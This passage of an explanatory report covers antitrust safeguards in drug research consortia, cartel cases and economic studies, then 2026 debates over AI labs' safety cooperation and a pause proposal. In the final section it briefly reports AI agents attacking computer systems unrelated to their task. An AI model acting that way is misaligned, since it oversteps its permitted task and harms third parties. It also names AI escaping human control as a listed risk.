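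Sanofi gives the most detail on what to do after the meeting. Its employees must inform the company's lawyers even if the discussion stopped as soon as they objected. They then check the minutes, asking for them if none arrive, and formally request a correction if the record is wrong or omits their departure. An employee who has second thoughts a few days later can still contact the lawyers and send a message. Sanofi also allows staff to distance themselves afterwards from an informal conversation, such as one at a conference or in a chat group.

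None of these rules seems to deal with the fact that people who heard the information still know it. B's lawyer would probably want B's scientist to leave the June date out of any trip report and stay out of decisions about B's own heart drug until D announces its plan. If B had already decided to slow that drug, the lawyer should preserve the dated documents that prove it. The convenor should move any slides or chat messages that contain the date into counsel's files, where members can't see them.

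If B's scientist learns that two other members have secretly fixed a price, the usual instruction to tell the convenor may be bad advice. Under the US Justice Department's leniency policy, the first company to report a cartel it belongs to and cooperate can avoid criminal charges. Since 2022 the policy has also required a company to report promptly once it discovers the conduct. The European Commission offers the first company immunity from fines. Companies that come forward later get much less leniency. If there is any chance that B took part, even by staying silent, B should call its own lawyer first, because a report to the convenor could alert the other two. The associations' rules do not mention going to the authorities.

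### Penalties within a consortium

Neither ABPI nor scienceindustries names a penalty of its own. The only sanction among the three associations is Innovative Medicines Canada's condition of membership, which has no expulsion procedure to enforce it.

One reason for this caution may be that expelling a rival can itself violate antitrust law. Contreras and Vertinsky explain that companies in a joint research venture can often choose their partners freely, but courts would probably condemn an expulsion designed to help the remaining members fix prices or divide a market. The risk is also greater when the members have market power and the results are valuable, or when the group has promised open membership.

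In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985), a purchasing cooperative of office-supply retailers had expelled a member without notice, an explanation or a hearing. The Supreme Court held that the expulsion was not automatically illegal, because nobody had shown that the cooperative had market power or exclusive access to something its competitors needed. A drug consortium that expels a member could have a weaker defense if companies cannot realistically get a drug approved without the consortium's data.

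Expulsion would also be an odd response to most slips. Expelling D over one toxicologist's remark would deprive the project of D's data and discourage other scientists from admitting their own mistakes. The convenor could instead ask D to send someone else until the toxicologist has had more training. It could reserve expulsion for a company that breaks the rules deliberately or repeatedly. In that case, the convenor should give its reasons in writing, hear the company's answer and make the decision itself, so that the company's competitors don't decide whether it stays.

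### The drug consortia's public record

As of December 2026, there appears to be no public record of an antitrust complaint, investigation or breach involving the Biomarkers Consortium, C-Path, TransCelerate, the IQ Consortium or the Pistoia Alliance. Courts seal some files and agencies often keep inquiries confidential, so some cases may never have become public.

Antitrust authorities do pay attention to drug companies. European authorities made 26 antitrust decisions on medicines and related products between 2018 and 2022, with fines of nearly €780 million (European Commission, 2024). The best-known cases from those years were about excessive prices and about payments to delay cheaper generic drugs. Michael Cowie, an antitrust lawyer at Dechert, told a conference in June 2022 that US prosecutors had indicted executives in the generic industry but not in the brand-name industry (*Antitrust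 in Life Sciences*, 2022). Most of the drug companies in the research consortia are brand-name companies.

American agencies have also intervened over early-stage research, but mostly in mergers. Contreras and Vertinsky describe the FTC's response in 1996 to the merger of Ciba-Geigy and Sandoz, which created Novartis. Both companies held important patents on gene therapy, although the FDA had not yet approved any such treatment. The FTC feared that the merged company would hold back other companies' research by refusing to license the patents. To settle the dispute, Novartis agreed to license them to a major competitor, Rhône-Poulenc.

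That case shows that the FTC can object to a loss of competition long before there is a product. But companies have to notify the agencies of a large merger before they complete it. Nobody has to report what happened at a consortium meeting, so the agencies would normally hear of a problem only if someone complained or confessed.

The public record would look the same whether the consortia complied with the law, their lawyers dealt with breaches privately, or nobody outside noticed the breaches. Compliance is quite plausible, since these groups have lawyers and much of their research is far from becoming a product. Private handling is also plausible, because a company generally has no duty to disclose a breach and a plaintiff could use the disclosure against it.

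Collusion is especially hard to detect in research. A hospital that bought from a price-fixing cartel has invoices showing what it paid, but patients cannot see a drug that two companies quietly agreed to drop. They would also struggle to prove whether the drug would have worked or what it would have cost.

The lack of cases proves little because nobody knows how likely a breach is to become public. Suppose the consortia had 100 serious breaches over a decade, and each had an independent 2% chance of becoming public. The probability that none became public would be about 13% (0.98^100), so the clean record would be fairly good evidence against so many breaches. But if each breach had only a 0.1% chance, the probability of a clean record would be about 90%, and the record would be almost no evidence against them.

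In April 2026 the Chamber of Commerce and the National Association of Manufacturers filed a Supreme Court brief supporting the brand-name drug companies Sanofi, Eli Lilly, Novo Nordisk and AstraZeneca in a lawsuit against them over discounts on diabetes drugs. According to MLex's *Trade associations tell US Supreme Court membership doesn't support antitrust claims* (2026), the two groups urged the court to rule that belonging to the same trade associations does not count as evidence of a conspiracy. The case is not about research, but if shared membership did count, plaintiffs might make the same argument about consortia, and full minutes would become more valuable to the members.

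### The lysine cartel

Other industries have better-documented failures. Between 1992 and 1995, Archer Daniels Midland (ADM) of the United States, two Japanese companies and two South Korean ones fixed the price of lysine, an amino acid that farmers add to animal feed, and allocated sales volumes among themselves. To explain their repeated meetings, they created an amino acid working group within a genuine European association for feed additives and prepared a false agenda to hide what they were discussing.

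Courts have established these facts, largely because Mark Whitacre, an ADM executive, secretly recorded meetings for the FBI. ADM pleaded guilty in 1996 and paid a $100 million fine, which also covered its part in a citric acid cartel. In 1998 a jury convicted three ADM executives, including Whitacre, and all three went to prison. The European Commission fined the five companies about €110 million in 2000.

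An investigator who saw only the cartel's paperwork would have found a respectable association and a plausible agenda. No independent person was at the meetings to check the discussion against the agenda. An employee of the convenor could have done this while taking the minutes, but the companies might then have moved their real discussion to a hotel room. Requiring an agenda does little against people who are willing to falsify it, though it can keep honest scientists on topic.

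### The generic-drug cases

The American generic-drug litigation involves drug companies but not, as far as the public record shows, research consortia. Nearly all the states have joined a series of lawsuits alleging that manufacturers fixed prices and divided up customers for hundreds of drugs. They filed the first in 2016 against Heritage and 17 other companies over 15 drugs, and the second in 2019 with Teva as the lead defendant. A third covers 80 creams, ointments and other topical drugs. It names 26 companies and 10 individuals and will go to trial first, according to the Connecticut Office of the Attorney General's *Attorney General Tong Announces $29.6 Million Settlement with Glenmark* (2026).

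The states allege that executives at competing companies used industry dinners, cocktail parties and golf outings to prepare for their agreements, then kept in touch by phone, email and text message. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Court Approval for Nationwide Settlements* (2026) also lists trade shows and customer conferences. Executives allegedly called the portion of a market that each company could expect its "fair share." The states' evidence includes more than 20 million documents, call records, and a cooperating witness's two-volume notebook of conversations with competitors.

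Some of the alleged conduct has been admitted. Two former Heritage executives, Jeffrey Glazer and Jason Malek, pleaded guilty to federal charges in 2017. Between 2019 and 2023, seven companies, including Teva and Sandoz, admitted to conspiracies over particular drugs to resolve federal criminal cases. Their criminal penalties totaled about $680 million. These admissions do not prove the much broader conspiracy the states allege.

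A Connecticut judge drew a similar distinction in April 2026, ruling that a jury could find that Amneal had conspired to fix the price of an epilepsy drug, but that there was not enough evidence that it had joined the overarching conspiracy (Law360, *Connecticut et al v. Aurobindo Pharma USA, Inc. et al*). In August the judge sent most of the claims against G&W Laboratories to trial. Law360's *'Core' Generics Leader Must Face Most AG Price-Fix Claims* describes G&W, which has since closed, as one of four companies deemed most responsible.

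Several other defendants have settled. Glenmark agreed in July 2026 to pay $29.6 million, and Lannett, Bausch, Apotex and Heritage had already agreed to pay a total of $66.95 million. Sandoz's $400 million settlement, which sets aside $280 million as restitution, received a judge's preliminary approval in October (Law360's *States Win 1st OK Of $400M Sandoz Generic Price-Fixing Deal*). The Connecticut Office of the Attorney General had expected the first trial in late 2026, but Woolston (2026), in *Judge Sets Feb. Trial In States' Generics Price-Fixing Suit*, reported in August that the judge had chosen February, so no jury has yet decided any of the states' claims.

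If the allegations are true, the executives largely avoided formal meetings, so rules on agendas and minutes would have had little effect. A rule on attendance might have helped more. The states' phone database covers over 600 people who worked in sales and pricing. A research consortium can avoid bringing such people together with their competitors by not inviting them to its meetings, but it cannot stop them from meeting at a trade show.

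### The American carmakers in 1969

In January 1969 the Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association over a joint programme to control pollution from cars. The programme had begun in the 1950s, when Los Angeles had severe smog. The companies shared research and licensed their pollution-control patents to one another without charge, which seems like the kind of work a precompetitive consortium should do.

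The department alleged that the companies had also agreed not to compete in developing and installing the controls. Under such an agreement, no company would gain an advantage by fitting a device first, so none had much reason to hurry. The department also alleged that in 1964 the companies agreed to tell California that they could not fit exhaust controls before the 1967 model year, although they could have done so a year earlier. California then approved devices from other manufacturers, which triggered a legal requirement to fit controls to the 1966 models, and the carmakers were able to meet it.

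The companies accepted a consent decree, which is a court order negotiated by the parties, and a judge approved it in October 1969. They did not admit the government's allegations, and no court ever decided whether those allegations were true. The decree prohibited the companies from agreeing to delay pollution controls and restricted their exchange of confidential technical information. It also required them to license certain patents to outsiders free of charge.

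The settlement also left private plaintiffs without a judgment to rely on. Farmers who blamed smog for harming their crops sued, but in 1973 an appeals court rejected their antitrust claim for damages because their injury was too far removed from the market where the alleged restraint took place. Patients who never received a delayed drug could face a similar obstacle.

According to the government, the companies lacked a rule that each would decide alone when to adopt the results. Sharing a design for an exhaust device could have sped up the work, but agreeing on an installation date removed the reward for finishing first. The kidney consortium could avoid this by stating in its project plan that any member may use a new test as soon as it likes, and may tell regulators it is ready when others are not.

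### The European carmakers in 2021

On 8 July 2021 the European Commission found that BMW, Daimler and the Volkswagen group had broken competition law at technical meetings about diesel cars. Their engineers were working on a system that sprays a urea solution called AdBlue into the exhaust to remove harmful nitrogen oxides. Using more AdBlue can clean the exhaust better, but it requires a bigger tank or more frequent refills, so a company that wanted to sell a cleaner car had to decide how much lost space or inconvenience its customers would accept.

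Between 2009 and 2014, the companies discussed AdBlue tank sizes, average AdBlue consumption and how far a car could travel between refills. In these talks they reached the understanding not to clean exhaust beyond the legal minimum, although the technology would have allowed it. The Commission found no agreement on prices or customers, and no indication that the companies had coordinated over the illegal software behind Volkswagen's separate emissions scandal.

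The companies acknowledged their part in the cartel and settled. The Commission fined Volkswagen about €502 million and BMW about €373 million. Daimler avoided a fine of about €727 million because it had revealed the cartel. The Commission reduced the fines by 20% because it had never before prohibited a cartel solely for restricting technical development.

The Commission also told the companies which parts of their cooperation raised no competition concerns. They could standardise the AdBlue filler neck, discuss quality standards for the liquid and jointly develop a software platform for dosing it. The first two helped drivers refill any car with suitable liquid, and the shared platform still let each company choose how much AdBlue its cars used.

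An agenda item called "AdBlue tank size" would have looked harmless to most lawyers. A reviewer would have needed to know that a bigger tank could mean a cleaner car, and then ask whether each company would still be free to build one.

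## Which procedures changed behaviour

A procedure changes behaviour if companies would have said or done something different without it. Suppose company D's toxicologist prepares a slide giving the date D will stop its heart-drug trial, and counsel deletes the date before the meeting. Counsel's review kept company B from learning the date. If the toxicologist had never meant to mention the date, the review would have made no difference, yet the minutes would look the same in both cases. A procedure can also change behaviour for the worse, such as by making a scientist keep quiet about a failure that others could have learned from.

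To apply this test, a researcher has to compare meetings that use a procedure with similar meetings that don't. Researchers can't make this comparison for consortia that nobody has sued, because outsiders rarely know their rules and never hear their discussions. Full access would not solve the problem, because a consortium with strict rules probably has cautious members who would behave well anyway. Consortia that discuss risky subjects may also hire more lawyers, which could make lawyers look ineffective.

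A large consortium could run the missing experiment on whether having a lawyer at meetings reduces risky remarks. If it had 90 working groups that met monthly, it could send a lawyer to half of them, chosen at random, for a year. Each half would hold 540 meetings. If risky remarks came up in 10% of the meetings without a lawyer and 5% of those with one, an observer would count about 54 such meetings without a lawyer and 27 with one, which is probably too large a difference to be chance. But the members would have to let somebody write down every risky remark, and a plaintiff could later demand the list.

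The closest evidence comes from economists, who have looked for signs of collusion among companies that do research together and have studied communication between rivals in laboratory experiments.

### Studies of research joint ventures

In *Do Research Joint Ventures Serve a Collusive Function?*, Sovinsky (2022) used a change in the US leniency policy for companies that report their own cartels to address that question. In 1993 the Justice Department made protection from criminal charges automatic for companies that came forward before an investigation began, made it available in some cases afterwards, and extended it to their employees. From 1994 individuals could also come forward on their own. Applications rose from about one a year to more than one a month, so anyone planning a cartel had more reason to fear being reported. The change did not affect the scientific benefits of joint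 research, so it should not have deterred companies from joining research ventures if they were joining only for the science.

Sovinsky, building on an earlier draft by Sovinsky and Helland (2012), combined the ventures' legal filings from 1986 to 2001 with financial data on publicly traded US companies. After the change, a company's probability of joining a given venture fell by an average of 41% among makers of computers and semiconductors, 34% in telecommunications and 33% in petroleum refining. The probabilities themselves were small. In the broadest group of computer and electronics makers, for example, the probability was about 1.1% and the drop about 0.3 percentage points.

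Two facts support her interpretation. The drop almost entirely disappeared when she tested other years as the date of the policy change. Congress also extended the NCRPA to joint production in 1993, but that should have encouraged companies to form ventures, so it is unlikely to explain the drop.

Sovinsky acknowledges that she could not fully control for other events, such as the dot-com boom and the reorganisation of the telephone industry. The petroleum result loses statistical significance once she allows for the effect of joining on research spending. She chose the three industries partly because of their history of antitrust cases. When she pooled companies from all industries, her main estimates of the drop were only 1.5% to 4%. She did not study drug companies separately. Fines also rose sharply in the same years, which may have made some companies that were not colluding more nervous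 about meeting rivals.

The study suggests that some companies valued research ventures partly as a way to collude, and that the fear of being reported kept some of them out. It can't show whether an agenda or a lawyer would have had the same effect, because the filings don't describe how the ventures ran their meetings.

Duso, Röller and Seldeslachts (2010), in *Collusion through Joint R&D*, looked instead at what happened to companies after they joined a research venture. Useful research should lower members' costs and help them win customers from companies outside the venture. If the members collude, they cut output to raise prices, and outsiders gain some of the lost sales. A fall in the members' market share therefore suggests that collusion has outweighed any gain from the research.

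Three economists started with 785 ventures registered between 1985 and 1999 and matched about 1,000 of the participating companies to financial data. Companies whose ventures included no direct competitor gained 3.4 percentage points of market share over three years, while the average change was close to zero for companies whose ventures did include one.

The number of competitors a company met mattered more. For each company, Duso and colleagues counted the direct competitors it met across all its ventures, as a share of all competitors in its industry. Companies in the top quarter lost 2.8 percentage points of market share, while those in the bottom quarter showed no significant change. The economists estimated that losses begin when a company meets more than about 18% of its competitors, though this figure is rather imprecise. Of the 678 companies that had ever shared a venture with a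 competitor, 198 had passed that point. In the published version, Duso, Röller and Seldeslachts (2014) also concluded that large networks of direct competitors make collusion more likely.

If the kidney consortium had ten members in an industry of 40 companies, each member would meet 9 of its 39 competitors, or 23%. That exceeds the threshold but would not show that the members were colluding. The study assumes that successful research helps members and hurts outsiders, whereas any drug company can use a kidney test once regulators have accepted it. It also defines competitors by broad industry codes, although two makers of heart drugs may be each other's only serious rivals and still account for a tiny share of the drug industry.

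The study reports that in 1999 the oil company Chevron met nine of its competitors through its ventures, but no more than five in any one venture. So a lawyer who reviews one consortium's agenda sees only part of a company's contact with its rivals. Each company could keep its own list of which employees meet which competitors, and where, since no convenor can do this for it.

### Laboratory experiments

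*Spillovers from legal cooperation to non-competitive prices* (Hinloopen, Martin and colleagues, 2024) points out that data on real cartels mainly cover those that the authorities caught or the members disclosed. In laboratory experiments, researchers can observe all the participants, who play competing sellers and earn money according to the prices or quantities they choose. The researchers also decide who may talk, when and about what.

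Talking generally helps sellers collude. Fonseca and Normann (2012) found that it raised profits for any number of sellers, with the largest gain in medium-sized groups. The sellers also continued to collude after the researchers cut off communication. Stopping a discussion of trial dates after ten minutes may therefore be too late, because the companies could act for years on what they heard.

Rules about talking are less useful when there are very few competitors. In *Why Factors Facilitating Collusion May Not Predict Cartel Occurrence*, Fonseca, Li and Normann (2018) ran experiments with two, four and six sellers and found that, without communication, two sellers colluded more easily than larger groups. If only two companies are developing a type of drug, each may infer enough from public trial registers to slow down when the other does, whatever the consortium's rules.

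Freitag, Roux and Thöni (2020), in *Communication and Market Sharing*, compared "hard" information, meaning verifiable facts about sellers' past actions, with "soft" information, meaning unverifiable statements about the future. Soft information raised prices substantially, while hard information raised them only slightly. This supports the lawyers' usual distinction between old data and future plans. For the kidney consortium, it suggests that counsel should worry more about a remark like "we'll probably wait and see what the others do" than about ten-year-old rat studies.

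Legal cooperation can also weaken competition without any forbidden talk. In an experiment reported in *Does R&D cooperation facilitate price collusion?* (Suetens, 2008), participants could sign binding research contracts before they set prices. They colluded more on price in periods with a contract than in periods without one.

Hinloopen and colleagues studied a similar effect with 580 participants, who set prices in one market and then in another. Some could make a binding price agreement in the first market, but nobody could discuss prices in the second. Among sellers who were paired with a new partner each round, the agreements raised the share of second-market prices above the competitive level from 40% to 63%. A list of prohibited topics could not have prevented this, since the participants never discussed the second market.

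The effect disappeared under several conditions, some of which resemble a consortium. On average, second-market prices did not rise in groups of three or when the same two sellers met in every round, and a consortium typically has many members who meet for years. Prices also did not rise significantly when a seller faced a different rival in the second market. That result gives some support to separating the people who do joint research from those who decide on prices and launches, but only by analogy, because a company's scientists and sales managers work for the same employer.

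### An experiment on refusing to talk

*Communicating Cartel Intentions* (Andres and Bruttel, 2024) reports the experiment closest to an actual meeting rule. It put 453 people in groups of three, with two sellers and an observer who played the competition authority. The sellers set prices from 0 to 10 for twenty rounds. Competition should have pushed the price down to about 1, while a price of 10 gave the sellers the highest joint profit. After ten rounds, each seller said whether they wanted to discuss prices with the other.

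In one version, a chat window then opened for every pair, whatever the sellers had answered. Andres and Bruttel told some pairs what both sellers had answered but did not tell the others. The table shows the average price over the last ten rounds in pairs where at least one seller had declined to talk.

| What happened | Pairs | Average price |
|---|---|---|
| The chat opened, and the sellers did not see each other's answers | 26 | 7.28 |
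| The chat opened, and the sellers saw that at least one had declined | 21 | 5.24 |
| The chat stayed closed, and the sellers saw that at least one had declined | 44 | 5.54 |

When sellers could see the refusal, prices were about two points lower, roughly the same as without any chat. Five pairs discussed prices openly even after seeing a refusal, and their prices averaged 4.97, compared with 9.14 for the seven pairs that did so without seeing one. The difference is large, but both groups are very small.

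This is probably because collusion depends on trust. A seller who raises the price expects the other seller to do the same, and a visible refusal weakens that expectation. If B's scientist objects aloud to the remark about D's trial, D has less reason to expect B to collude. The reasoning in the European cases on public distancing is similar.

The comparison with a consortium is imperfect. The sellers refused before the conversation began, whereas a scientist usually has to interrupt one. They also set their own prices, while B's toxicologist may have no say over B's heart drug. And the refusal reduced the harm from collusion, which needs both sides to agree. B could exploit D's June date on its own, and would still know the date after someone objected.

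Penalties also change how people talk. In another experiment, *Choosing between explicit cartel formation and tacit collusion* found that participants were significantly less likely to discuss price-fixing openly when they faced possible sanctions, and that prices were lower when the talk was less explicit. Andres and Bruttel found less clear evidence of the same effect. Sellers avoided explicit agreements in 35 of 60 conversations when the penalty depended on what they wrote and did, but in none of 14 when merely opening the chat exposed them to a penalty. However, under the second rule a pair could chat only if both sellers wanted to, and among such pairs the difference between the rules was small enough to be due to chance.

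### Practitioners' experience

Practitioners know things that experiments cannot show, but their experience is hard to use to test particular rules. Before the 2011 cancer workshop, fear of antitrust law had made some drug companies reluctant to work together on experimental drugs, so the law evidently changed their behaviour. We cannot tell from this which procedure was responsible, or whether the projects they avoided would have harmed anyone.

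The companies that planned to share factory capacity for COVID-19 treatments left a better record, because their request to the Justice Department listed what they would not share. Those limits may well have narrowed the exchange, but the request doesn't show what the companies would have shared without them, because their lawyers wrote it after deciding what it should cover. We would need an earlier draft or a frank account from somebody involved to know that.

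A useful first-hand account would identify the dataset a company offered, how it wanted to share the data, the rule that led counsel to object and what the group did instead. A general complaint about lawyers is not enough, because a company may blame antitrust law when it really wants to protect a patent or avoid embarrassment. Convenors could collect these accounts anonymously and publish the totals once a year. For example, a convenor might report that counsel had removed 12 agenda items, then approved 9 in another form and kept 3 out.

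Surveys of antitrust lawyers can show which procedures they trust and how often clients ask for help. The surveys measure effects less well, because lawyers rarely hear about remarks that nobody reports and have some interest in believing that their advice works. Studies of compliance programmes have the same problem as comparisons between consortia, because companies that pay for good programmes may be more careful to begin with. A good programme may even record more breaches than a poor one, because it encourages people to speak up. It would be fairer to compare two divisions of one company, where one received training a year before the other for reasons unrelated to risk.

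### Ranking the procedures

None of this evidence measures a drug consortium's meeting rules directly, but the rules can still be ranked by how they work and how much of that mechanism researchers have observed.

| Rank | What the procedure does | Examples | What rests on data | What rests on reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Keeps information from reaching a rival | Pooling by the convenor, coded samples, slides cleared in advance, no sales staff | Talk between sellers raises prices, especially talk about future plans | That the same holds for drug pipelines |
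| 2 | Gives someone the power to stop a discussion | A lawyer or chair who can halt the meeting, a right to object | A visible refusal cancelled the effect of talking in one experiment | That an interruption works as well as a refusal beforehand |
| 3 | Leaves a record | Minutes, attendance lists, saved chats | Sanctions make talk less explicit, and a greater risk of exposure went with less joint research in some industries | That minutes make exposure more likely |
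| 4 | Only reminds people of the rules | Opening statements, handouts, lists on a website | Nothing in these studies | That people remember the rule and act on it |

Procedures that keep information from a rival rank first because they work even if nobody at the meeting is paying attention or willing to object. A company cannot delay its own drug in response to a trial date it never received. The reasoning for these procedures is nearly as strong as the data. However, they are the most likely to damage the research, since coding a sample may hide something that another scientist needs to know. They also control only the consortium's own channels. Some generic-drug executives allegedly made their arrangements with rivals at dinners and by phone, where no convenor could have coded the information.

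The same document can belong in different rows of the table, depending on how it is used. A prohibited-topics list keeps information from reaching a rival if counsel uses it to remove an item from the agenda, but it is only a reminder if the convenor emails it to members once a year. An agenda does little unless somebody with the authority to change it reads it before the meeting. A group that can afford only a few precautions would probably get better value from paying a lawyer to read the slides for a sensitive meeting than from paying one to write a longer policy.

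The power to stop a discussion ranks second because a single experiment and a plausible mechanism support it. Someone has to recognise the problem within seconds, and other toxicologists are usually the people who best understand a toxicologist's remark. The power is therefore more useful when every participant has it, as at Innovative Medicines Canada, which ends a topic when any participant is unsure about it.

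Expulsion is a more doubtful way to enforce the rules. Hinloopen and colleagues describe a 2015 experiment by Normann and others on groups of companies that legally bought supplies together. The groups led to collusion on prices only if they could exclude members, because the threat of exclusion let them punish anyone who broke an earlier collusive agreement. A consortium that can expel a company for talking about prices could also expel one for competing too hard, which is another reason to leave decisions about expulsion to the convenor.

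One could argue for ranking records above the power to stop a discussion, because Sovinsky's study covers real companies over sixteen years, while Andres and Bruttel's covers people in a laboratory for about an hour. But Sovinsky measured the effect of a policy that rewards confession, which is a much stronger threat than minutes. Companies can also falsify records, as the lysine cartel did with its agenda. Records probably deter people most when an employee of the convenor writes them, because the companies then can't control what they contain. People may also learn to be vague when records are kept. That is some improvement if vague agreements are harder to keep, though they are also harder to prove.

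Training is hard to place in this order. A lecture on price-fixing is a long reminder, but a session in which toxicologists practise interrupting each other when someone mentions a trial date could make the power to stop a discussion more effective. No experiment described here tested either kind of training.

### The case for reminders

Reminders come last because these studies provide no evidence that they work on their own, and people who intend to fix prices already know it is illegal.

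The best defence of reminders from the chair is that they make it easier to object. A junior toxicologist who interrupts a senior one seems to accuse him of something. If the chair has just asked everyone not to mention the status of any compound, she can say, "I think that's what we were asked to leave out", and he can apologise without much embarrassment. Everyone has heard the same request, so she doesn't have to explain the law or wonder whether the others will support her. If visible refusal is the main thing that prevents collusion, even a small increase in people's willingness to object could be worthwhile.

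Short reminders also take little time. If a consortium holds 240 meetings a year with 20 people at each, a three-minute statement like the one IPEC-Americas uses takes up 240 person-hours a year. A ten-second sentence about the day's samples takes up about 13, and the toxicologist is more likely to remember it when she needs it.

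## Safety talks among AI companies and antitrust law in 2026

Frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable AI models, have much the same problem as the kidney consortium. Each has to test its models for dangers, such as whether they could help someone make a biological weapon, and all would learn more by comparing methods. But the labs are rivals, so antitrust law applies to their talks. In September 2026 the head of one lab proposed that they also slow AI development together, and within about a week customers sued four of the labs.

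### What the labs share now

The labs' main standing body is the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta are now members too, according to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*. The members do not include Elon Musk's SpaceXAI or any start-ups.

The Frontier Model Forum runs a system for its members to share information about threats. The Forum's *Privacy Notice* lists security vulnerabilities, safety classifiers (programs that detect dangerous requests or answers) and threat intelligence as examples. Most of this information is technical, but members sometimes include personal data, such as what a suspected attacker typed and when. The Forum uses confidentiality obligations and other restrictions to limit the use of this personal data to safety and security work.

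The notice contains no antitrust rules, and it is unclear whether the Forum has published any elsewhere. The Forum's executive director, Chris Meserole, testified in 2026 about distillation, in which a company trains a model on the answers of a stronger one, as Chinese labs have done with American models. Just Security reports that Meserole said antitrust concerns had made members careful even about discussing how to detect distillation, and that they had not discussed how to counter it at all.

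Meserole's complaint is more specific than most complaints about antitrust law because Meserole named a subject that rivals had avoided, but it doesn't show that discussing the subject would have been illegal. Just Security attributes much of the caution to uncertainty. A researcher who finds a flaw in several companies' models needs to warn the others quickly, but a company's lawyers need time to examine the facts. According to Just Security, NCRPA notifications rarely suit such informal contacts, and a business review letter can take months. These objections are fair for two researchers with an urgent problem but weaker for the Forum, whose members could sign one written agreement for a planned programme of work and file a notification.

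### The Senate bill

By late June 2026 Anthropic had raised the possibility of a coordinated, verified pause in AI development, and Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warned that antitrust law might prevent it. On 23 July, Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced S. 5105, the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*. It would exempt two kinds of conduct from antitrust law:

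- Companies could exchange information or assistance about certain AI security risks, in good faith and only to deal with those risks.
- They could agree to delay or limit the release, use, development, training or testing of AI, if their only purpose was to reduce those risks. They would first have to send the Justice Department a written notice of the specific risk and the scope of the restriction.

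The bill lists six risks. An AI system might fall into the hands of China, Russia, North Korea or Iran, for example through distillation, in a way that threatens national security. It might help someone develop chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapons, disrupt critical infrastructure, or escape human control. It might improve itself in a way that creates one of these dangers, or be vulnerable to break-ins. Economic harm is not on the list, so the exemption would not cover an agreement among the labs to slow AI down to protect jobs.

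The exemption would be an affirmative defence, so the companies would have to prove that it applied. They would need to show that, more likely than not, they had acted in good faith and for the permitted purpose, and that at most an "insubstantial part" of the action served any other purpose. Suppose two labs delay their new models for two months because the models are good at breaking into computer systems. If emails show that one lab also wanted more time to sell its old model, that lab might lose the defence. A company that receives information would also need internal controls to limit other uses of it.

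Under the bill's exemption for sharing information, price-fixing, dividing up markets, monopolisation, boycotts and exchanges of price or cost information would remain illegal. The exemption for agreements to delay does not include that list, perhaps because an agreement to withhold a model from some customers could itself look like a boycott. A price-fixing scheme would still fail the test of purpose. But if two labs agreed that one would release its model to hospitals first and the other to banks, and gave safety as the reason, a court would have to judge the arrangement by its purpose alone.

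The Attorney General could ask a court to stop an agreement likely to increase AI security risks overall, even if the companies had proved their good intentions. But the companies would not need the department's approval, and the bill sets no waiting period after the notice. NCRPA notices appear in the Federal Register, but notices under the bill would be confidential, so customers might never learn that several labs had agreed to hold back a model.

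The sponsors presented the bill mainly as a defence against foreign distillation. *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (Office of Senator Adam Schiff, 2026) describes the second exemption as covering delays in the deployment of high-risk models, although the bill's text also covers development and training. It lists Google and several AI safety groups among the bill's supporters. The bill does not appear to have become law, since antitrust experts were still debating in mid-November whether Congress should enact an exemption.

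### The waiver request and the lawsuit

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) around 12 September. He argued that AI had begun to speed up its own development and could outrun people's ability to control it. He cited an incident in which a group of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. Amodei proposed three steps. First, each lab would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, which Anthropic promised to do regardless of what other labs did. Labs in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, governments would seek a global arrangement.

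Only the second step needs an agreement between rivals, and Amodei conceded that some forms of it were "legally challenging" and would require government support. Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that Amodei wrote that certain safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver.

Constantin's *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (2026) reports that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, quickly promised to match the commitment on evaluators. Altman then said that OpenAI did not intend to wait for an exemption or legislation. On 15 September, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks and saw no need for a waiver, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026).

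The same day, the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of AI companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption together. In his view, regulation would keep newcomers out while the exemption would let the established companies coordinate. Godoy (2026) noted in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* that Ferguson was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic.

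Four consumers filed *Buist v. Anthropic PBC* in a federal court in northern California on 18 September, alleging that Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated Section 1 by agreeing to slow the improvement of competing products. They seek triple damages and an injunction on behalf of a class of customers. The plaintiffs do not allege that the safety concerns are fake. They also do not object to the companies asking the government for rules, according to Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). American law generally protects such lobbying.

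The plaintiffs rely on public statements and press reports, without internal documents or minutes. They treat Amodei's essay as an offer and Altman's response as acceptance. As Stan explains, they also argue that the labs showed they knew the plan was legally risky by asking for a waiver, and showed intent by going ahead without one.

That may not be enough, because under *Twombly* the plaintiffs must present facts that suggest an agreement, and welcoming a rival's proposal is not clearly a promise to carry it out. Anthropic made its commitment on evaluators unilaterally. The claim against SpaceXAI looks especially weak if it depends on Musk's favourable reaction to the essay, which Karpf (2026) mentions in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* Lehane's statement probably helps the plaintiffs most, because it confirms that three of the four defendants had been in contact for weeks. Any minutes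 of those talks could now matter a great deal to both sides. No ruling in the case appears to be public as of early December 2026.

The labs have not obtained a waiver either. In October the Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", an attempt to keep competitors out, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. That report describes companies seeking a broad exemption from Congress and regulators, whereas Amodei had asked for a narrow one. In April, however, the administration had promised to help companies coordinate against distillation.

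### Three kinds of cooperation

The legal risk of "safety cooperation" depends heavily on what the labs do together, though much of the argument over a waiver treats such cooperation as one activity.

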